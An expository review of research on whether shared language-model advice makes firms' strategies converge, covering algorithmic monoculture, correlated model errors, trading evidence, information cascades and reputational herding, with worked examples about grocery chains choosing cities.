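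Details left to the model can also matter far more in a business plan than in a Kaggle program. A random seed of 42 rarely changes a program's results much, but suppose the model assumes, without being asked, that a new store must repay its cost within five years. That assumption could rule out the same slow-growing cities for all ten chains without any director discussing it.

If Burtch is right, similarity between firms should depend more on which steps executives leave to a model than on how many hours they spend with it. It should also appear first in assumptions that boards rarely discuss, then spread to larger choices as executives come to trust the model's judgement over their own. Burtch himself expects approaches to converge more when people believe the model knows better. No one has yet tested these predictions with company data.

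### Market entry, investment and prices

Apart from work on start-up funding and share trading, very little research examines whether firms that consult language models make more similar strategic choices. There is strong evidence that AI has made some kinds of writing more alike, and moderate evidence that the substance can stay varied when people keep control of it. There is no good estimate of whether AI has made decisions such as where to open stores more or less alike.

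The closest examples of converging strategy come from pricing. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap*, an article from the business school INSEAD, cites recent cases in hotels, grocery retail and housing in which AI tools for pricing and promotions aligned competitors' actions without any coordination. These cases show that such alignment can happen, but not how often. They also involve systems that learn from the same market data and pursue similar goals, which is quite different from a strategist asking ChatGPT for advice.

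*Striking the Balance*, a research project at the University of Mainz, looks at strategy as a whole. Its hypothesis is that a moderate focus on AI makes a firm's strategy more distinctive, because the firm can build on its strengths, while a heavy focus makes it less distinctive, because everyone has access to the same technology. This hypothesis still has to be tested, and it concerns a firm's focus on AI, which is different from its use of AI for advice.

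A convincing study would need to randomise the advice real firms receive. A similar approach has already worked with information about competitors. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, run through a long-standing Bank of Italy survey. The researchers corrected some firms' mistaken beliefs about how much technology their competitors had adopted, to see whether those firms would change their own investment.

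To test for strategic convergence, the researchers would have to assign whole markets rather than single firms, because variety can only be measured across a group and firms without the model could copy rivals that had it. If they had 3,000 firms in 300 markets of ten, they could give every firm in 150 markets a language model and training to use it for strategy, and offer firms in the other 150 an equal amount of human advice. They would then record signed leases, prices and capital spending, and compare the effective number of options in the two sets of markets.

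The same experiment could test Burtch's delegation account. In some markets, firms would ask the model for a recommendation, and in others they would write a plan first and then ask the model to criticise it. If the account is right, choices would be more similar in the first group. Comparing markets where all ten firms use one model with markets where they use several would show how much having a choice of suppliers reduces this similarity.

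Firms in the comparison markets could still use ChatGPT on their own, which would make the measured effect too small. Usage records would help correct for this. *How Organizations Use AI* calls for research that connects such records with companies' output, organisation and long-run performance, but firms may hesitate to share what they asked about their next expansion. The study would also have to run for years, because a chain that chooses a city this spring may not open a store there until 2028.

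A staggered launch like Change.org's would be cheaper. If a company that sells planning software to retailers added a language model in some states a year earlier than in others, researchers could compare where the retailers in each group opened their next stores.

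## Algorithmic monoculture and correlated bets across an industry

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms whose errors are strongly correlated. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a field planted with one crop. Because there is little data on corporate strategy, researchers have to estimate the harm of a monoculture from mathematical models, tests of language models, and financial markets.

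### Shared components and shared errors

Either part of the definition can hold without the other. If all ten grocery chains use ChatGPT, they share a component but may still make different mistakes, because each gives the model its own sales data. Ten unrelated models have no shared component, but all of them might still overrate Raleigh. An industry's risk depends on how often the errors coincide, and the number of suppliers is only a rough guide to that.

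Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to study how often language models choose the same wrong answer. On the larger one, with 349 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often.

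On the smaller leaderboard, with 71 models, two models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average ones. A chain that replaces one leading model with another may therefore keep many of the same errors. One possible reason accurate models agree more is that the few questions they miss may have an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

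How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that the excess can nearly disappear when researchers change how they expect independent models to behave, or which models and questions they include. For example, a baseline that accounts for hard questions leaves less agreement to explain. The choice of baseline matters for deciding whether AI is to blame, but it matters less to the ten chains, which lose money together in Raleigh whether their models share a flaw or the city was hard to judge.

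### A better adviser that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate than the firms' own judgement and there are no unexpected shocks. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows that value.

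1. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, but the algorithm gives the same ranking to both.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first, and that firm takes the top candidate on its list.
3. The other firm takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two worth nothing, so a firm cares only about its chance of hiring the excellent one. In this invented example, a firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm puts her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

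If both firms use their own rankings, the firm that hires first gets her 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the other two candidates. The second firm then hires her if its own list ranks her first (60%), or second behind the candidate already hired (half of 20%). The chance that one of the firms hires her is 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%, or an average of 44% per firm. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless the algorithm ranks her third, so the chance is 85%.

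| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | A hires her | B hires her | Either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ranking | Own ranking | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm | Own ranking | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Whatever B does, A is better off with the algorithm. Its chance rises from 44% to 50.5% if B uses its own ranking, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if B uses the algorithm. The same is true for B. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and each has a 42.5% chance instead of 44%, because the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the loss of a second ranking.

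Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it uses a less accurate ranking.

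The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, each therefore earns what it would have earned by using its own ranking against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is less than each would have earned if both had used human rankings. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, adopting it is strictly the best choice for both firms, but both are still worse off than if neither had adopted it.

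The trap disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, the trap exists only when the algorithm puts the excellent candidate first between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

### From hiring to strategy

The model fits best when firms compete for something only one of them can have, such as a takeover target or an empty supermarket on a good corner. If two chains ask the same language model which of three small rivals to buy, they are in almost the same position as the two employers.

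Choosing a city differs from hiring because more than one chain can choose the same city. All ten can open in Raleigh and divide the same shoppers, so shared advice might hurt them more than it hurts the employers, who each hire different people. But a city is worth more to a chain with a warehouse nearby, so the chains may not all want the same one. A chain can also combine the model's advice with its own judgement, which Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms can't do.

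The trap also depends on the firms' own rankings being independent. If the two employers' own rankings had been identical, they would have missed the excellent candidate 20% of the time, and the algorithm's 15% would have been an improvement. Rankings by managers who read the same business press, or copy one another, are somewhere between independent and identical.

Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the value of hires to the firms. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) consider customers in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, and find that better information can make competitors more alike even without a shared adviser. Their simplest example involves three companies that sell predictions, but the same reasoning applies to grocers. Suppose 60% of shoppers want a cheap store and 40% want an upmarket one, and three chains know only this. Two chains open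 cheap stores and one opens an upmarket store, so every shopper finds a suitable store.

Now suppose better data shows that there are two districts of equal size, with 40% of shoppers wanting cheap stores in one and 80% in the other. In the second district, all three chains run cheap stores, because each then gets a third of the district's shoppers, while an upmarket store would attract only 20%. Each chain now predicts shoppers' tastes more accurately, with an error rate of 30% instead of 40%, but 10% of shoppers across the two districts no longer have the kind of store they want.

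### How correlation widens an industry's results

Shared advice can also leave the average result unchanged and make firms succeed or fail together. Bets that tend to do this are called correlated. Let $X_i$ be 1 if firm $i$'s bet succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $p$ be each firm's chance of success, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two firms. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the sum contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the industry's success rate:

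$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\,p(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{n^2}=\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

Suppose ten chains each have a 70% chance of success. Half the time, they all follow the same advice and a single draw decides all ten results. Otherwise, each chain gets its own draw. The correlation between any two chains' results is then 0.5.

| Correlation | Expected success rate | Standard deviation | All ten fail | All ten succeed |
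|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 14 points | 6 in a million | 3% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 34 points | 15% | 36% |
| 1 | 70% | 46 points | 30% | 70% |

The chance that all ten fail rises from $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million, to about 15%. Adding more chains would hardly help, because the variance approaches $r\,p(1-p)$ instead of zero as $n$ grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation stays above 32 points however many chains there are. In terms of variance, $n$ correlated bets are equivalent to $n/[1+(n-1)r]$ independent ones, or about 1.8 for the ten chains.

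A measured correlation between language models is not enough to calculate how likely an entire industry is to fail together. Suppose instead that each chain separately decides whether to follow the shared advice, and follows it 71% of the time. The correlation is again 0.5, but the chance that all ten fail is only about 3%, because usually a few chains don't follow the advice.

Each chain's own risk of failure is 30% in every row of the table, so its shareholders have little reason to pay for independent advice. Joint failures hurt people who deal with the whole industry, such as suppliers, lenders and workers who could otherwise move to a surviving chain. A better adviser would make joint failures less common, but even if the shared advice raised each chain's chance of success to 80%, all ten would still fail together 10% of the time.

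The formula treats $p$ as fixed, which is unrealistic when rivals compete in the same market. If one chain does well in Raleigh by taking another's customers, their results are negatively correlated even though they made the same choice.

### Evidence from trading

Trading is a convenient place to look for correlated decisions because markets record every trade and soon show how it turned out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied in recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. The more capable two models were, the more similarly they failed to correct mispriced assets. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. This fits what Kim and colleagues found on the smaller leaderboard, but seven models form only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect of the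 provider.

Retrieving the same documents can also make models' decisions much more correlated. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested trading agents on past minute-by-minute cryptocurrency data. All the agents saw the same prices, and none could communicate. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when they retrieved entirely different documents and 0.41 when they retrieved the same ones. If their results were as correlated as their actions, ten agents would be equivalent to about seven independent bets with different documents, but only about two with the same documents. For the grocery chains, this suggests that web searches returning the same city rankings could be enough to align their plans.

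Some of the correlation may come from how developers train the models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) attribute this to preference optimisation, a kind of post-training that uses pairs of answers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports their finding that ten forecasters trained this way were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that would imply a correlation of nearly 0.7. The effect is stronger than the metaphor experiments of Fortier and colleagues would suggest, since the same kind of training made answers there only modestly more alike, perhaps because forecasts and metaphors respond to it differently.

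Using several models doesn't guarantee that all of them influence the outcome. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. When the agents read a factual announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement also explained the layoffs, their share was 57.4%, and the market swung from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

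In a second experiment with six other corporate events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test in different words. Which family gained often depended on the wording. These were small, fairly old models, but the same could happen with strategy. If the ten chains used three models between them and only one recommended expansion in response to a piece of news, all the new stores would reflect that model's judgement.

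The best field evidence comes from ChatGPT outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading in the same minutes of the previous five trading days. Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages, which suggests that a noticeable number had been using ChatGPT to trade.

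Share prices also moved together less during outages, when the main common pattern in the market explained 11% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17% at other times. Volatility fell by 9% overall, and its market-wide part fell by 27.5%, over twice the fall in the company-specific part. When ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by small investors tended to precede a short-lived price fall, which looks more like a shared overreaction than shared insight. This pattern was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because varied information leads to more varied answers.

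The outages were unplanned, so the comparison is much better than one between people who choose to use ChatGPT and people who don't. But the study's data don't show what anyone asked or which accounts used ChatGPT. It measures disagreement among investors only indirectly, through unusual trading volume. Thinner trading could also explain some of the fall in how much stocks moved together, because the price of a stock that trades less often takes longer to reflect market news.

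Other evidence suggests that AI's effect on investors depends on the setting. Hirshleifer and co-authors found that AI-written articles for investors were associated with less disagreement, more informative trading and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. On the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, however, the spread of AI-written posts preceded heavier trading and greater volatility. Less disagreement can therefore mean that investors are better informed or that they are making the same mistake.

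*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tries to estimate the cost to the whole market. Meng and Chen fit a model to the holdings of 10,957 investment managers from 2013 to 2024, estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between the signals that AI users receive, and conclude that AI makes losses in the worst events 18% to 54% larger. I give this range little weight as evidence about language models, because most of the data is from before ChatGPT and the extent of AI adoption is inferred from holdings becoming more alike, which has other possible causes. In the model, correlated signals alone make prices more volatile, but they multiply losses only if AI predictions also change the values they are meant to predict.

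Traders can reverse a decision within minutes, and price changes lead them to react to each other almost at once. A grocery chain decides over months, which gives its directors more time to depart from the model's advice, but it signs leases that last years, so a shared mistake is harder to undo.

### Replies to the case against monoculture

A common objection to monoculture is that it shuts some people out completely. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview even with 20 firms. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. Random selection is an odd baseline, though, because competent recruiters would also reject the same unqualified applicants.

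Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews matter much less than jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model.) With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. An applicant whom one firm narrowly rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because the top candidate has already taken a job. This argument depends on each firm hiring a different person. It does not apply to cities, because all ten chains can choose Raleigh and leave Tulsa without a new store.

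Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They accept that several different algorithms do better than a single one of similar quality, because their errors partly cancel out and because together they explore more. But they argue that a provider could combine those algorithms into one, called an ensemble, which would perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. They are unsure whether this is feasible.

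The benefit of an ensemble depends on how independent its members' errors are. Suppose three models each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a city will be profitable. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three instead produce one common judgment half the time, as in the earlier example of the chains, the vote is right 74% of the time.

An ensemble can improve average accuracy, but it doesn't make the bets less correlated. If all ten chains follow the 78% vote, they will all be wrong together 22% of the time. The provider could instead send each chain a different model's answer, which would make the bets less correlated but lose the extra accuracy.

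Another reply is that human decisions were never independent. If the ten chains were independent, the standard deviation of the industry's success rate would be 14 points. If their results already had a correlation of 0.3, the top of the range given earlier for human forecasters' errors, it would be 28 points. Consulting the same model might then raise the correlation to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 34 points, but most of the increase from 14 points would have existed before anyone consulted a model. Testing this reply requires evidence on how correlated strategic decisions used to be, since forecasters are only a rough stand-in for boards.

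The remaining reply is that the damage is limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended Jon Kleinberg's two-firm hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible assignment of advisers to firms, divided by their total value in the worst equilibrium, where no firm would gain by changing its adviser alone. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2, so firms that choose their own advisers get at least half of the possible value in any equilibrium.

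The proof compares the people hired under the best assignment with those hired in equilibrium, and there are two cases:

- **At least half of the best total comes from people whom other firms hire earlier in the equilibrium.** The industry has then already secured half of the value, though different firms may have it.
- **More than half comes from people who would still be available.** A firm could then switch to the adviser it has under the best assignment and expect to do at least as well with one of these people. Since no firm wants to switch in equilibrium, the firms' current hires must already be worth at least that much in total.

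In the example with the excellent candidate, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own ranking. That gives a 91% chance of hiring her, compared with 85% in equilibrium, so the ratio is only 1.07. But a bound of 2 allows an industry to lose half of the possible value. The ratio also compares the outcome with the best use of the available advice, so if all the advice is poor, results can be poor even when the ratio is low. Because the bound applies to expected value, it doesn't limit how often all the firms fail together.

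The proof needs several assumptions that may not hold for strategy. Each candidate must be worth the same to every firm, and only one firm can hire each. Different sources of advice must err independently, but Kim and colleagues found evidence that language models do not. And for any two candidates, each source must be more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. A bias shared by the models can violate this last assumption. If they nearly always recommend differentiation, they will rank the options incorrectly wherever low cost would be the better strategy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the bound on the loss loosens gradually as such errors become more severe, and that the loss has no limit if the errors are unrestricted.

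The bound also depends on what firms compete over. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses writers who share a model and finds that the corresponding ratio can grow without limit. In its model, other people benefit when a writer is distinctive, but the writer ignores that benefit when deciding how far to conform. The hiring models have no such benefit, because a candidate's value doesn't depend on the rival firm's choice. If shoppers value having different kinds of grocery store, the writing model may fit grocers better than the hiring models do.

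## Herding, information cascades and reputational conformity among managers

Firms that receive the same advice also see each other act on it, and a manager can easily mistake one opinion for several. Economists speak of herding when people or firms make the same choice as those around them. Three mechanisms can produce it:

- **A common signal.** Firms act alike because they have the same information, as when ten chains put one question to one model. None of them needs to see what the others do.
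- **An information cascade.** A manager sees what earlier firms chose and rationally concludes that their choices outweigh her own evidence. She copies them, so her evidence never reaches the firms that decide after her.
- **Reputational conformity.** A manager makes the common choice because being wrong alone would hurt her career more than being wrong in company. She may privately think the choice is a bad one.

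### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing one after another between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

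If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. By ignoring it, she made the others worse off, an effect Banerjee calls the herd externality. He shows that a group may do better if its first few members have to choose without seeing anyone else's choice.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a run of copying ends in the wrong choice. Suppose Raleigh is as likely to be a good market as a bad one, and each grocery chain has private evidence that is right with probability $p$. The first chain follows its evidence. The second makes the same choice as the first if its own evidence supports it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both enter, the third enters regardless of its own evidence, and so does every later chain. If only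 one enters, the two choices cancel out, and the next pair decides as if it were the first.

Each pair starts a correct cascade with probability $p(1+p)/2$, a wrong one with probability $(1-p)(2-p)/2$, and none with probability $p(1-p)$. In a long enough line of chains, the cascade is therefore correct with probability

$$\frac{p(1+p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

If each chain's evidence is right 60% of the time, a cascade settles on the right choice 63% of the time, hardly better than one chain deciding alone. If ten chains pooled their evidence and voted, they would be right 73% of the time.

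Cascades also start early. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, uses a version of the model in which undecided people follow their own evidence. In this version, fewer than four people on average act on their own evidence before a cascade begins, even when that evidence is barely better than a coin toss.

A cascade that rests on two or three early choices is fragile, however many firms have joined it. Public news can stop it even if that news is weaker than one firm's private evidence. The 1992 paper gives a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. But they could taste it themselves, so the reversal may have been ordinary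 learning from experience.

The simplest models give each firm a yes-or-no choice. A real chain also decides how many stores to open, and rivals who see it open twelve rather than two can infer that its evidence was strong. When firms have a continuous range of choices, their behaviour usually converges on the right one. Rising prices can also stop a herd, just as rising rents in Raleigh would put off later chains. But the economists Chari and Kehoe found that even with continuous choices and changing prices, herds return once investors can choose when to act.

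### Counting one adviser five times

Now suppose a manager initially thinks expanding is as likely to be right as wrong. She then gets evidence against expanding, of a kind that is right 60% of the time. A language model whose advice is right 70% of the time recommends expanding. She then sees four rivals announce expansions.

Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds. Her own evidence and the model's advice together give

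$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{14}{9},$$

or a 61% chance that expanding is right. If she treats each rival's move as a further independent signal that is right 70% of the time, she gets

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5\approx 46,$$

which is 98%. But if all five firms heard the same advice, the rivals' moves add nothing and the right figure is still 61%.

The four rivals presumably have their own evidence, but their moves don't reveal it. A firm whose evidence is right 60% of the time does better to follow advice that is right 70% of the time when the two conflict, so all four would expand whatever their evidence showed. If all five firms had evidence against expanding and pooled it with the advice, they would find only a 24% chance that expanding is right, but each firm deciding alone would still expand.

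Rivals' moves would be informative again if their evidence were better than the model's advice. A rival with evidence that is right 80% of the time would follow that evidence when it conflicted with the advice, so its expansion would show that its evidence was favourable.

A shared adviser can thus have the same effect as a cascade without any firm moving first. Bikhchandani and his co-authors proved in 1992 that releasing public information before the first decision can leave some people worse off, and advice that every firm receives can do the same. If the advice is right 61% of the time, every chain follows it and is right equally often. Without it, the first two chains would be right 60% of the time and later ones 62% to 63%. Advice that is right 70% of the time leaves all of them better off. As in the hiring model, the adviser does harm when it is only slightly more accurate than the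 firms' own judgement.

### Noticing the common source

Managers rarely know whether a rival consulted a model. They might suspect it if several rivals announce the same move in the same week and give similar reasons. They could also ask the model the question a typical competitor would ask, leaving out their own company's data, and check whether the answer matches what the rivals are doing.

A manager can correct most of the error without proof that all five firms heard the same advice. The table shows how confident she should be, depending on the probability she assigned beforehand to shared advice rather than five independent recommendations.

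| Chance of a shared source, before seeing the rivals move | Confidence that expanding is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 61% |

Even a small suspicion that rivals share an adviser has a large effect, because their unanimity is evidence that they do. Four firms with the same adviser will not disagree, as firms with separate advisers who are each right 70% of the time often will. A manager who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 43% after seeing all four expand.

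Many people fail to make this correction. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) gave participants estimates that partly repeated the same information, and many counted the repeated part more than once. Most could do the arithmetic but did not think about where the estimates came from. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent signals had a large effect on their beliefs. If managers are similar, asking in a board meeting who advised the rivals could help a good deal.

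But noticing the common source may not change the manager's decision. If her firm would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, she should expand whether her confidence is 61% or 98%. The correction matters when failure would cost more. If the firm would lose twice as much as it would gain, she needs to be more than 67% confident, so the corrected figure of 61% is too low, although the mistaken 98% would have justified expanding. The correction might also lead her to open one store first instead of four.

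Managers who notice herding still can't recover the evidence that other firms ignored. The best field evidence of this loss comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked with the site to hide other people's forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. People who saw more of the public information made better individual forecasts but put less weight on their own information, and the average forecast became less accurate. Grocery chains could pool what they know only by telling competitors about their plans, which competition law may forbid.

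### Being wrong in company

Everyone in Banerjee's model keeps the full benefit of a good choice, but a manager who invests shareholders' money doesn't, and she may care more about how the decision makes her look. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that such managers may copy others' investments and ignore their own substantial evidence, which is rational for them but bad for society.

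Suppose half of all strategists are able, but nobody knows which ones, including the strategists themselves. The able ones all see the same evidence about Raleigh, which is right 80% of the time. The others' evidence is no better than a coin toss. Raleigh is as likely to be a good market as a bad one. One chain has entered, and the strategist at a second chain has evidence against Raleigh.

- **If she stays out,** observers conclude that the two strategists' evidence differed, so they can't both be able. If Raleigh succeeds, observers will put the chance that she is able at 13%. If it fails, they will put it at 53%. Both results are equally likely, so she can expect 33% on average.
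- **If she copies,** and observers expect everyone in her position to do so, they learn nothing about her. The chance stays at 50%.

Being right alone would raise the strategist's reputation by 3 points, and being wrong alone would lower it by 37. So she copies the other strategist, even though their evidence cancels out.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required able managers to make correlated errors, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, showed that it generally doesn't. When the managers' evidence is independent, the second manager has no reason to copy the first if success and failure looked equally likely at the start. If the investment looked even slightly more likely to succeed, she copies, because the safest way to look able is to choose whatever will probably turn out right.

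A shared language model could either weaken or strengthen managers' reputational reasons to conform. If observers know that every strategist consults the same language model, agreement with rivals is weaker evidence of ability, and copying becomes less attractive. But the language model's advice may also shape which choice looks right before anyone acts. In the symmetric version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, even the first manager to act hides her evidence when the shared starting belief is stronger than that evidence. If everyone knows that an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends Raleigh, a strategist whose contrary evidence is right 60% of the time will choose Raleigh even if no rival has moved yet.

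Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, found that concern for the current share price can lead managers to do what the market expects instead of what their own better information supports. In their model, this wastes more information than herding among profit-maximising firms. If investors ask the same language models which cities a grocer should enter, its managers could face pressure to follow advice they never requested.

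### Why organisations come to look alike

Sociologists have a broader explanation of conformity, in which firms want to appear legitimate as well as competent. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in an established field become more similar even as their leaders try to change them. They described three kinds of pressure:

- **Coercive pressure** comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government that funds it.
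- **Mimetic pressure** comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful.
- **Normative pressure** comes from professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts DiMaggio and Powell's example of WNET, a public television station in New York. When the government cut its funding, the station had to avoid offending critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure. WNET then looked much like other broadcasters. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees across the country, because they spread a few models of organisation everywhere.

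A language model could spread standard practice in a similar way, at much lower cost. The pressures could also reinforce each other. A bank that uses a model to assess business plans might favour plans that the same model would have written, and managers would soon learn to submit them. However, DiMaggio and Powell were mainly explaining why organisations have similar structures and practices, not why their strategies converge. Two grocery chains can have identical departments and planning procedures and still open stores in different cities.

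Conformity can also affect the choice of adviser. In Meng and Chen's market model, fund managers face career pressure to use AI because their peers do. As this pressure gradually increases, adoption suddenly jumps, and the market moves from varied methods to a monoculture. Using AI for too long also erodes the managers' own skill, so easing the pressure back to its earlier level does not reverse the change. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of fund managers.

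### Whether AI advice gives cover

Following a well-known adviser can protect a manager whose decision fails. Barber, Heath and Odean, in *Reason-Based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, recall that managers of computer departments often bought expensive IBM machines when cheaper ones were probably just as good. As the saying goes, nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. It is less clear whether following ChatGPT will give managers the same protection.

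The most relevant experiment comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of standard or unusual care. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who had rejected the advice and given standard care.

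If this carried over to business, a strategist would be safest following a model that recommended the conventional option. She would look worst if she overruled it and failed, because she would have gone against both the model and common practice. But the doctors who rejected standard advice also gave unusual care, so some of the blame may have been for the treatment rather than for ignoring the AI. Medicine also has a recognised standard of care, while business decisions such as where to open a supermarket have no equivalent.

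Using AI can also damage a person's reputation. In a series of experiments reported in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other help. The employees' decisions had not failed, so this is evidence about attitudes to AI users in general, not about blame for bad decisions.

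The two findings are compatible. A manager may be better off following the model's advice without mentioning it, at least until she needs a defence. This would help explain why many of the executives in Capgemini's survey were uncomfortable disclosing their use of AI in decisions. This silence would make double counting more likely, because rivals would see the expansion without learning what prompted it.

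Much may depend on whether companies save their conversations with models. If a chain does, shareholders could later discover that its strategist went ahead with Raleigh against the model's advice. Knowing this, she might follow advice she believes is wrong, avoid asking, or rephrase the question until the model agrees with her. Experiments on doctors and office workers don't show which of these responses is common among executives.

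### Telling the mechanisms apart

Similar choices alone are not enough to identify which mechanism is at work. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that, in a simple case, managers who care only about profit and managers who care only about reputation make the same choices. Researchers would also need to look at timing, private beliefs and incentives.

| Observation | Common advice | Cascade | Reputational conformity |
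|---|---|---|---|
| Chains commit before seeing each other's choices | Choices still match | Choices match much less | Choices match only if everyone knows the conventional option |
| A new version of one model favours Boise | Its users shift together | Chains shift only after seeing others do so | Little changes until Boise looks conventional |
| The owner runs the chain | Follows the advice as often | Copies as often | Copies less often |
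| Managers give confidential forecasts | They favour the chosen city | They favour the chosen city | They may favour another city |

Confidential forecasts are probably the most useful of these. A researcher could pay managers for accurate predictions that their employers and investors never see. If many predicted that their own company's expansion would fail, neither a cascade nor common advice would explain the decision well. Asking managers for predictions both before and after they saw rivals' moves would help identify cascades and double counting.

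A fall in copying after minor bad news is a less reliable sign of a cascade. It would count against reputational conformity, which should last as long as rivals keep going. But chains that follow shared advice with only 61% confidence could also change their minds, and managers in a cascade might be too confident to react if they had counted each rival as a separate opinion.

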